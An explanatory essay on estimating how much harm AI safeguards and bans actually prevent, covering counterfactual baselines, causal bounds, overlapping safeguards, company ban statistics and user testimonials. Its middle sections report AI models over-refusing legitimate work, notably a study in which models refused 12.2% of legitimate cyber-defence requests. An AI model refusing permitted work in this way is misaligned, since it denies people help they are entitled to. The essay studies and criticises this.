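# Measuring the harm that AI systems and their safeguards prevent

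## What it means to say that a harm was prevented

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems try to prevent harm by training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning accounts that abuse the service. Other organisations use AI itself as protection, as when a bank uses a model to look for fraudulent payments. Many of these developers and organisations publish figures for the harm they have prevented. Prevented harms never happened, so they can't be counted the way thefts or crashes can. Someone has to estimate what would have happened without the protection, and the published figure can be no more accurate than that estimate.

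If a company reports that it blocked 10,000 requests to its chatbot last year, nobody can tell from that count how much harm it prevented. Some will be one person's rewordings of the same request before he gave up. Others will come from people who meant no harm, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a poisoning. Of the people who did mean harm, many would have failed even with the chatbot's full help, and others will have switched to a rival's product.

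A safeguard is anything that a developer adds to an AI system to stop it causing or assisting harm, such as refusal training, a filter or an account ban. The company's filter is a safeguard because it restrains the company's own product. The counterfactual for a safeguard is what would have happened without it, with all else the same. The bank's fraud detector is an AI system that prevents harm which criminals would have done with or without AI, and the counterfactual for such a system is what would have happened without the system itself. Anyone measuring prevention must choose an alternative to measure against, called the baseline.

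Statisticians write the comparison as a pair of potential outcomes. For a single case, such as one person over one year, Y = 1 if the person suffers the harm and Y = 0 if not. Y(0) is the outcome without the safeguard and Y(1) is the outcome with it, so there are four possible combinations.

| Y(0), without | Y(1), with | What the safeguard did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Prevented the harm |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing: no harm either way |
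| 1 | 1 | Nothing: the harm happened anyway |
| 0 | 1 | Caused the harm |

Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses the standard name for this difficulty, the fundamental problem of causal inference. When the filter blocks a request and no harm follows, the company observes Y(1) = 0. It would observe the same if the request had come from the novelist, so it can't tell a prevented harm from a false alarm by looking at its records.

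### Choosing the baseline

For a chatbot, there are three situations to compare: no chatbot, an unguarded chatbot, and a chatbot with safeguards. Suppose criminals in a city would carry out 100 successful frauds a year without AI, 160 with the unguarded chatbot, and 120 with the guarded one. The safeguards then prevent 160 − 120 = 40 frauds a year, while the chatbot as sold adds 120 − 100 = 20. Both figures are correct, but a press release that gave only the 40 would leave readers thinking that the product had made the city safer.

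The number of frauds prevented would be higher if the unguarded chatbot were more dangerous, even if the number of actual frauds stayed the same. If criminals would have committed 300 frauds with the unguarded chatbot, the same 120 actual frauds would mean that the safeguards prevented 180 instead of 40, but nobody in the city would be better off.

Risk modellers tend to start from the world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a "baseline risk" for a scenario in which nobody uses a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), relying heavily on historical frequencies and past incidents. It then estimates "marginal risk", the amount that language models add. Uplift, the field's term for the increase in one person's chance of causing harm, is also measured against a baseline without AI. Scenarios in which humans lose control of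 an AI system are an exception, because they have no AI-free version to serve as a baseline.

The choice of baseline can be disputed even for an AI system whose only job is protection, where the world without the system seems the obvious comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a driverless car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The collision is eight seconds away, and the passenger, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. The manufacturer compares this with a car that does nothing, and concludes that the system spared Bob a worse injury. Bob compares it with a car that alerts him, insists that he would have swerved and got away unhurt, and concludes that the system injured him. The formal model does not settle who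 is right, but it shows that they disagree because Bob counts alerting him among the car's possible actions and the manufacturer does not.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) conclude in *Counterfactual harm* that a question about harm is incomplete until someone names the default action, which is the action used for comparison. Suppose a patient takes a treatment that can cure but never kills, and dies. Compared with no treatment, the treatment did no harm. If another patient dies because a doctor withheld that treatment when clinical guidelines required it, the doctor's inaction may well have done harm compared with following the guidelines. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question, just as a drug trial has to specify whether the comparison is a placebo or an older drug. This seems right, but it lets a company choose the default that makes its results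 look best, so a prevention figure is hard to interpret if it is published without its default.

### From blocked requests to prevented harm

Once the baseline is fixed as the same chatbot without the filter, the 10,000 blocks can go into a simple account:

Net prevented harm = B × v × s × L × (1 − m) − C

The table gives the meaning of each term, with invented but not outlandish values.

| Term | Meaning | Value | Result so far |
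|---|---|---|---|
| B | Distinct blocked attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 attempts |
| v | Share that were truly harmful | 0.1 | 1,000 harmful attempts |
| s | Chance that such an attempt succeeds without this safeguard | 0.02 | 20 successes |
| L | Loss per success | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| m | Share displaced elsewhere | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| C | Harm that the safeguard itself causes | $100,000 | $400,000 |

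The $1,000,000 is gross prevented harm, the harm that the filter stopped. The $400,000 is net prevented harm, which subtracts the harm that moved elsewhere and the harm that the filter caused. Multiplying the 10,000 blocks by the $50,000 loss gives $500 million, 1,250 times the net figure. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation implicitly sets v, s and 1 − m to one and C to zero.

B has to count distinct attempts, because a person who rewords one request thirty times is still planning one fraud. The term v is the share of blocked cases that were harmful, which engineers call precision. In the definition of s, "without this safeguard" means that every other safeguard stays in place, so s is zero for any request the model would have refused anyway. The displacement term, m, covers harm that a block moves to another tool, target, time or method.

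C is the easiest term to forget because it falls on people the company was not trying to stop. With v at 0.1, the filter turned away 9,000 legitimate requests, so the assumed $100,000 is about $11 per request. At $56 per request, the filter would do more harm than good. False refusals (legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks or a model declines) can be common. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that an undefended model left 8% of 100 harmless prompts unanswered. The figure was 26% behind a guard model, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful, and 39% with an added instruction that primed the model to refuse. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that an attacker who cannot get a harmful answer out of a guarded system may still be able to make it refuse ordinary users.

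The result depends heavily on terms that nobody observes. If s, the chance of success, is 0.002 instead of 0.02, the gross figure drops to $100,000, half of that harm moves elsewhere, and the filter shows a net loss of $50,000 for the year. A company could defend either value of s, since it has never seen what the people it blocked would have done next.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the terms are correlated. Skilled attackers are more likely to succeed and probably also more likely to find another tool. Suppose that half of all blocked attackers go elsewhere, but 90% of the 20 who would have succeeded do. Then only $100,000 of the $1,000,000 stays prevented, and subtracting C brings the net figure to zero. So m should be based on the attempts that would have done damage, weighted by that damage, and not on all blocked users, even if the share of all blocked users who went elsewhere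 is easier to find out.

These corrections all lower the figure, but accounting for deterrence would raise it. A criminal who has heard that the company bans accounts and reports offenders may never type the request, and B does not include attempts that were never made. If the filter's reputation deterred another 1,000 harmful attempts with the same prospects, the account would miss a further $1,000,000 of gross prevented harm. A well-known safeguard could prevent more harm through deterrence than through blocking, and a fall in the number of blocks might then be a good sign.

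### Why a group effect does not show who was saved

Experiments avoid many of these guesses by randomly assigning people to have a safeguard or not. The difference between the groups estimates the safeguard's average effect. If 10% of people without the safeguard suffer some harm, and 6% of people with it do, epidemiologists would report a prevented fraction of (10 − 6)/10 = 40%. They would also report a number needed to treat of 1/0.04 = 25, meaning that 25 people must have the safeguard for one fewer harm.

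It is tempting to add that the safeguard saved 4% of the people who had it. The experiment does not show that. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much such data can reveal about individuals. Treat "no safeguard" as the possible cause of the harm. The share of people the safeguard saves is then the share with Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, and it must lie between these limits:

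max[0, P(harm without) − P(harm with)] ≤ share saved ≤ min[P(harm without), P(no harm with)]

With the figures above, the lower limit is 10% − 6% = 4%, and the upper limit is 10%, the smaller of 10% and 94%.

Two imaginary populations of 1,000 people each show where the gap comes from. In both, 100 people would suffer the harm without the safeguard. In the first, the safeguard saves 40 of them, fails the other 60, and harms nobody else. In the second, it saves all 100 but causes the harm in 60 others. An experiment would measure the same harm rates in both populations, 10% without the safeguard and 6% with it. These rates show only that the safeguard saves 40 more people than it harms, not how many it saves.

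The range narrows to exactly 4% if the safeguard never causes the harm it is meant to prevent, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This is easy to believe of a payment filter, which hardly ever causes a fraud, but doubtful for a chatbot that refuses to discuss overdoses. The refusal may keep one person from taking a lethal dose and keep another from learning that a friend needs an ambulance. If the friend dies, the death caused and the death prevented cancel out in the average.

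The same reasoning applies to testimonials. If somebody had the safeguard and came to no harm, the chance that the safeguard prevented it is the share saved divided by the 94% who stayed unharmed, which is between about 4.3% and 10.6%. If somebody lacked the safeguard and suffered the harm, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is at least 40% and possibly 100%. Tian and Pearl point out that epidemiologists often report the 40% as if it were the probability itself. That is correct only if monotonicity holds and nothing else that affects the harm also affects who has the safeguard.

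Kallus showed that the range narrows as one learns more about the individuals. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people are known targets, whose risk falls from 90% to 50% with the safeguard, while the other 900 face a risk of about 1.1% with or without it. The totals are still 100 and 60. But the safeguard can have saved at most 50 of the targets, because only 50 of them stay unharmed, and at most 10 of the others, because only 10 of them would have been harmed without it. The range therefore shrinks from 4–10% to 4–6%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains how knowing the way the causes connect also helps. For harms that come in grades, such as small and large losses, *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that one formula gives the tightest possible limits for any number of levels.

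Combining an experiment with records of what people do when left to themselves can be even more informative. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of a man who chose to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The experiment alone suggests a 12.5% probability that the drug caused the man's death, but the two sets of data together raise it to 100%. The experiment implies that if none of the 2,000 people who chose for themselves had taken the drug, 28 would have died. The non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so no user would have died without the drug, and the drug killed the two who did. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the numbers are contrived, but a company with both a trial of its safeguard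 and its ordinary logs could attempt the same calculation.

People disagree about whether any of this should affect decisions. Richens and colleagues consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% survive, yet doctors prefer the treatment that never kills. Compared with no treatment, that one saves 30% of patients and harms none, while the other saves 40% and harms 10%, so both have a net benefit of 30 percentage points. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the same idea to decisions by AI agents. It defines the harm of a decision as the expected value of max(0, outcome under the baseline decision − outcome under this one), with higher outcomes better. Taking the maximum prevents one person's gain from cancelling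 another's loss.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, get 16% and 20% for the same two treatments, instead of 0% and 10%. They compare each treatment with every available alternative, including the other treatment, and take a cured patient as the standard. Of the 20% who die under the gentler treatment, four in five would have lived under the harsher one, which gives the 16%. They object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. The same objection applies to AI. If the unguarded chatbot is the default, a company that ships it without safeguards has, by definition, done no harm by leaving them out.

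Beckers and colleagues connect this to a dispute in precision medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to the patients whom a treatment hurts. Under the standard rule, a decision-maker needs only the 4%, and it doesn't matter whether the safeguard saved 40 people or saved 100 and hurt 60. Most people, and certainly those who were hurt, would want to know which had happened.

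### Two safeguards, each sufficient alone

So far we have considered one safeguard at a time. Real systems have several, which creates a problem that better data would not solve. For example, a criminal asks a chatbot for a phishing kit. The chatbot has both a filter and refusal training, and either would stop the request. If only one were removed, the other would still stop it, so the subtraction gives zero for each. By this measure neither safeguard prevented anything, even though the criminal would have got the kit if both had been absent.

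Philosophers studied this puzzle long before chatbots existed, in cases where one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without the heart attack implies that it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead make the comparison while holding some facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

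Their definition of a cause works for any outcome, including the absence of a harm, so it also applies to the phishing request. If the filter acts first, the model never sees the request and so never refuses it. If we keep the model from refusing and remove the filter, the criminal gets the kit. The filter therefore counts as the cause of the prevention, and the refusal training does not. If two filters read the request at the same moment and both block it, the request stays blocked when we remove one and keep the other as it was. The cause is then the pair, and each filter is only "part of a cause".

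Richens and colleagues answer differently, using a version in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. They separate the theft's total effect, which is zero because Bob loses the clubs either way, from its direct effect, which ignores the fact that Alice's theft prevented Eve's. Which effect matters depends on the question. A pickpocket who takes one dollar before a rival can take two has still robbed the victim, so the direct effect counts. A person who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture acts because of what the shot prevents, so Richens and colleagues use the total effect in that case, although the two stories have the same causal equations. For the phishing request, the filter's total effect is zero and its direct effect is one phishing kit withheld.

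Each side has a fair objection to the other. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose which causal paths to count can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival rule counts harm where there is none. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and an officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper fires. The rival rule holds fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot. On that assumption a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. Much the same doubt applies to giving a safeguard full credit for preventing a harm when a reliable backup was in place.

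The disagreement has large effects on published totals. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful requests, the filter would stop 900 and refusal training would also stop 900. If 850 of these are the same requests, the two together stop 950.

| Rule for giving credit | Filter | Refusal training | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes if only this safeguard goes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| What it would stop by itself | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
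| Whichever acts first, with the filter in front | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Average over both orders | 475 | 475 | 950 |

The company's log will match the third row, but it would show the reverse if engineers placed the filter after the model. The fourth row is the Shapley value, a convention from game theory for dividing a joint result. Its shares add up to the total, but they don't describe any observable event. Overlap on this scale may well be realistic, since *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that guard models tend to catch what the model would refuse anyway.

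In the accounting formula, s is the chance of success with every other safeguard still in place, so the formula follows the first row. This suits a company deciding whether to drop its filter, because it shows that dropping it would let through 50 more harmful requests. But adding up the separate results gives only 100, when the safeguards together prevented 950. To measure that total, the company has to treat the whole set as one safeguard and compare the chatbot with all of them to the chatbot with none.

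## What companies and users report: counts of blocks and accounts of harm averted

The most common prevention figures are counts of what a company stopped. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. Anthropic publishes no estimate alongside these figures of what the banned users would have done if they had kept their accounts.

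Companies also publish threat reports, which cover far fewer cases in much more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. The report tries to judge how much more harm each hacking group caused with AI than it would have caused without it, looking at speed, scale and depth. This comparison does not measure how much harm the bans prevented.

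"Disrupted" can also describe operations stopped before or after they did harm. When Anthropic banned them, some of the influence campaigns had reached almost no one, but some of the hackers had already done their damage. One group had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counts the networks of accounts it has disrupted, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts the total at more than 40 since February 2024. In October 2026 the company announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Those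 numbers measure harm the campaign did before the ban, whereas the harm prevented would be the articles that never appeared.

How much harm a ban prevents also depends on what the banned user was doing with the chatbot. The Russian operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and less often to generate fake material, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In some of those reports, they took credit for events they had not caused. Banning such an account mainly deprives a propagandist of help with internal reports.

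In its 2025 report, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave one group of malware developers anything they could not have got from public sources. That is reassuring about the models, but it weakens any claim that banning the group prevented harm, because taking away a tool that added little prevents little. The ban may still have slowed the group down, since OpenAI found that the people it banned were mostly trying to make existing work more efficient. In its 2026 cases, by contrast, Anthropic describes lone operators running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier, so banning one of them could have prevented much more harm.

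### Why a count can rise when nobody is safer

Trends in bans are hard to interpret, as Anthropic's figures show. The table adds figures for two earlier half-years, from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
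| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year. Misuse may have grown, but the number of users may have grown too, and Anthropic has changed its description of what bans are for. In 2025 it described bans for breaking its usage policy. The 2026 description adds its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported regions policy, so some of the 11.4 million may be people banned only because they live in a country where Claude is not available.

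The child-safety figures have a similar problem. Anthropic sent 613 "pieces of content" to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, and 15,079 "reports" in the first half of 2026. Both the unit and the detection method changed. In 2025 the company said it matched uploads against known images. By 2026 it was also using a classifier that recognises new images, and this classifier accounted for 2,018 of the reports.

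Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. A man in Bangladesh who was mass-producing fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A French-speaking hacker in the same threat report ran his campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. His traffic was mixed in with that of the keys' real owners, so he could do a great deal of harm without adding an account of his own to the total.

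When people retry, a count of blocks can look best when the protection is failing. Suppose 100 people each make ten harmful requests, and a filter stops each request with an independent probability of 95%. The filter will block about 950 of the 1,000 requests. But the chance of stopping all ten of one person's requests is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so around 40 of the 100 people will get at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that recognises a request will often recognise its rewordings too, which lowers the number of people who get an answer, but people also learn from being refused, which raises it.

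Wrong blocks usually make up most of a count, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. If 1,000 of a million requests (0.1%) are harmful, a filter with 95% recall (the share of harmful requests it catches) blocks 950 of them. If it also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it makes 9,990 wrong blocks. Its precision is then 950/10,940, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten blocks are wrong. The first row of the table shows this example, and each of the other rows changes one thing about it.

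| Situation | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Total blocks | Precision | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 | 8.7% | 50 |
| Twice as many requests, same mix | 1,900 | 19,980 | 21,880 | 8.7% | 100 |
| Stricter filter: 99% recall, 2% false alarms | 990 | 19,980 | 20,970 | 4.7% | 10 |
| Harmful share rises to 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 | 49.0% | 500 |

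A company that published only its total would report that blocks had roughly doubled in all three cases. In one, the service has simply grown. In another, engineers have tightened the filter, which now catches 40 more harmful requests but also wrongly blocks 9,990 more harmless ones. In the last, the service has become much more dangerous, and ten times as many harmful requests get through.

### Wrong blocks and what they cost

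Wrong blocks count toward C, the harm that the safeguard itself causes. If the other terms keep their values from the first section, the filter at the starting point breaks even when the average wrong block costs its victim about $48.

Companies publish very little that could be used to estimate the number of wrong blocks, let alone the harm they do. Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of all bans, so at least that many were mistakes in its own view. If bans that nobody appealed were mistaken as often as appealed bans, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but many of them will open another account or use another chatbot instead.

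Users can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Sometimes even someone who has read the whole request can't tell whether a block was wrong. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic blocked the request but acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as to a more dangerous virus. The block belongs in C if the applicants were ordinary virologists, but otherwise it may have prevented more harm than any other block that year. John Thickstun,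 a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that companies are in an uncomfortable position when they have to make such judgements for society without democratic oversight.

The best evidence on wrong refusals comes from computer security, where defenders routinely have to ask about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models, which were from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%.

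The models tended to refuse where the students most needed help. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other requests. Stating that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement, but only 13.7% of the same requests when the researchers removed it. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attacks because attackers so often make them falsely.

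The true refusal rate could be higher or lower than 12.2%, although Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds. They counted refusals with a program that searched for phrases such as "I can't help", then had three people check 200 answers. The program had marked 100 of the 200 as refusals, and the people marked only 70. The two agreed on 80% of the answers, which means that 35 of the program's 100 refusals were not refusals and that it missed 5 among the other 100. If the same error rates held for all 2,390 requests, about 189 of the 291 marked refusals would be real and the program would have missed about 105 more, which again gives a rate of about 12%. This estimate is very rough because it relies on only five missed cases.

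The harm those refusals cause is much less certain. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, argues that they slow the response to an attack and weaken the analysis, while attackers can use tools that refuse nothing. This is plausible, but the study did not measure it. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper gives no result. A student can rephrase a refused question in a minute, but an automated defender may not be able to, and could leave a vulnerability unpatched.

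Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that decisions to refuse a request take into account the help legitimate users would lose. They found that three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for exactly the same actions, because the opening words were different. Their framework ignores the stated purpose and scores each request on how much of an attack the answer would perform, how harmful that attack would be, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The last score, a base rate for each kind of request, matters because the benefit to defenders adds up over many users, while a few skilled attackers do most of the damage. The scores are expert judgements, and someone still has to decide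 how much risk to accept for a given amount of help.

### Sampling what got through

Online platforms can estimate how much harmful material still reaches users instead of counting what they stop. Facebook and YouTube have both published such estimates. The platform draws a random sample of what its users saw, reviewers label each item, and the harmful share of the sample is an estimate of prevalence. For a chatbot, the sample would consist of answers the system delivered.

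Prevalence distinguishes the situations that looked alike in the count of blocks. At the starting point in the table above, the filter lets 989,060 requests through and 50 of them are harmful, so prevalence is 0.005%. It stays the same when the service doubles in size, falls to 0.001% with the stricter filter, and rises to 0.05% when the share of harmful requests goes up. A retry changes it only if it succeeds. Most importantly, a company can't improve the figure by blocking more harmless people. That would make it very slightly worse, because the same 50 harmful answers would be a share of a smaller total.

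Measuring rare harms by random sampling requires very large samples. If 0.005% of answers were harmful, a company would have to review about 200,000 to expect ten harmful ones. If reviewers checked 10,000 answers and found none that were harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on prevalence would be about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. For a service that gives a billion answers, that limit would be consistent with as many as 300,000 harmful ones. Companies can get better estimates by sampling more heavily from conversations that a classifier flags as suspicious, then weighting the results to match the whole service. But no sample of ordinary traffic will show whether a safeguard stops the one person in a hundred million who is trying to make a weapon.

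Reviewers can also fail to recognise harm. In its 2025 report, OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or part of a crime. A reviewer who sees only a polite message translated into Spanish will pass it, even if the user then sends it to ten thousand pensioners as part of a scam.

Even a perfect prevalence figure describes only what happens with the safeguard in place, not what would have happened without it. Prevalence might fall because the filter improved, because a criminal gang moved to another chatbot, or because millions of schoolchildren signed up for homework help and harmful requests became a smaller share of the total. The figure also doesn't count requests that were wrongly blocked. To measure those, a company needs a second random sample, drawn from the requests it blocked, which would directly show the filter's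 precision. We would learn much more from the two samples together than from a count of 11.4 million bans, although neither would show what the blocked people would have gone on to do.

### What a single case can establish

One case in Anthropic's September report concerns a French advertising agency that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news websites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. Anthropic banned the agency and says it did so "before it could build an authentic audience".

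The investigators traced the sites to one operator through their shared hosting and watched near-identical articles appear within three minutes of each other. There is no reasonable doubt that the network existed, that it was meant to deceive or that Claude wrote its articles. The claim about the audience is a forecast, and the evidence in the report mostly points against it. The operators created many of the fake accounts in June and July 2025, and the earliest bans in the report date from December, so the network apparently had at least four months to find readers, yet most of its articles attracted hardly any.

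Anthropic also reports that the influence operations it found generally failed to reach a real audience. The exceptions were mostly campaigns backed by a state broadcaster. Without the ban, the agency would probably have published several thousand more articles that hardly anybody read. It might still have reached an audience later, since the articles were designed to climb search rankings, which takes time.

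Anthropic grades these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on a single platform) to six. The fake newspapers scored two. The scale is a sensible way to avoid exaggerating a threat, but it measures the reach a campaign achieved, not the reach it would have achieved had it continued.

The evidence that a ban prevented harm tends to be best when the ban came late. The hacker with the stolen keys had got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking, including political parties and media outlets. Somebody with that record would very probably have broken into more, and the record provides a basis for estimating s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. When a company stops an operation at the planning stage, it may prevent more harm, but there is no record of success from which to estimate how much.

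The records occasionally show what a person did right after a refusal, which is more useful than the refusal alone. A Russian operative running a radio station's news in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. The disinformation went ahead, but the refusal may have kept real people's names out of it. The account doesn't rule out that he added names himself.

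A well-documented case can therefore establish that somebody intended harm, had the means to attempt it and ran into a safeguard at a known point. One case is enough to show that this happens, but not how often, because the company chose which cases to publish. It also had reasons to choose flattering ones, which a later section discusses. A large set of cases reviewed in the same way is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, summarising the activity of each one. Such a set shows what users were doing, but it includes only those the company caught.

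### People who say that a chatbot saved them

Users also report prevented harm, and some of their accounts are hard to dismiss. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that on at least one occasion it had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

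The researchers recruited participants in late 2021 by emailing a list of Replika users. Participants had to be adult students who had used the app for more than a month, and they received a $20 gift card for a 40-to-60-minute survey. The researchers sorted the free-text answers into categories. The comparison group was the other 976 Replika users, so the study can't show what happens to similar students who have no chatbot.

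How respondents were selected matters a great deal, because people who found Replika useless or upsetting would tend to leave within a month, and people who died can't answer a survey. If Replika had driven thirty students to suicide and saved thirty others, the survey would have found the same thirty rescues and no deaths. The survey may also have missed some rescues. The thirty students mentioned suicide without being asked about it, so a direct question to all 1,006 might well have turned up more. Maples and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and call for further study before anyone draws conclusions. Their correction, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, adds a missing funding acknowledgement and does not change the results.

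Even if all thirty users accurately reported how they felt, they can only guess what would have happened without Replika. Some might have called a friend. Others may owe their lives to a safeguard within the app, because at the time Replika referred anyone who used words associated with suicide to a crisis line. The paper also describes the harm inconsistently. Its abstract refers to Replika halting "suicidal ideation", which means thinking about suicide, while its results refer to attempts. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and most attempts are not fatal, so thirty reports of either kind do not mean that thirty lives were saved.

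*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a later review from 2026, contrasts the figure with a test of 29 commercially available chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a crisis. Both findings could be true, since a chatbot might relieve the loneliness that leads to a crisis but be useless once the crisis begins.

Another 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Subtracting that from the 3% would not show that chatbots do more harm than good, because the surveys covered different ages and products, and encouragement to self-harm is not the same as self-harm. But anyone who accepts users' reports of rescues has to accept their reports of encouragement too, since net prevented harm depends on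 both.

### Spotting scams and committing them

OpenAI estimates in *Scam operations* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than others use it to commit them, and puts the protective uses in the millions each month. This comparison looks closer to a net figure than a count of blocks does, but the company gives no method for either estimate.

OpenAI's ratio of scam checking to scamming is "up to" three, which gives an upper limit but no lower one. Scam checking is also easier to count, because someone who pastes in a text message and asks whether it is a scam makes the purpose clear. OpenAI reports that most of the scammers' requests were for simple tasks, such as a translation or a friendly sales message, which are harder to recognize as part of a scam. If the company misses a large share of these requests, which seems likely, the ratio is too high.

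The number of uses also doesn't measure how much harm ChatGPT causes or prevents. In a hypothetical month, ChatGPT might handle three million scam checks and one million scam requests. If one check in 100 stops a person who would otherwise have paid, ChatGPT spares 30,000 victims. If each scam request produces a message that reaches 50 people, and one in 1,000 of them pays but would not have fallen for a clumsier version, ChatGPT creates 50,000 victims and does net harm. If each message reaches only ten people, it creates 10,000 victims and does net good, although the ratio of checks to scam requests is still three to one.

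OpenAI also states that for every scam operation in the report, it saw the model help people identify the scam correctly. One success per operation would make this claim true, so it doesn't show how often the model was right, and it leaves out anyone the model wrongly reassured. People who ask whether a message is a scam are already suspicious, and many would have kept their money anyway. OpenAI could learn more by asking a random sample of them, when they paste in the message, whether they had been about to pay.

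## Tests that remove one safeguard to see what it contributed

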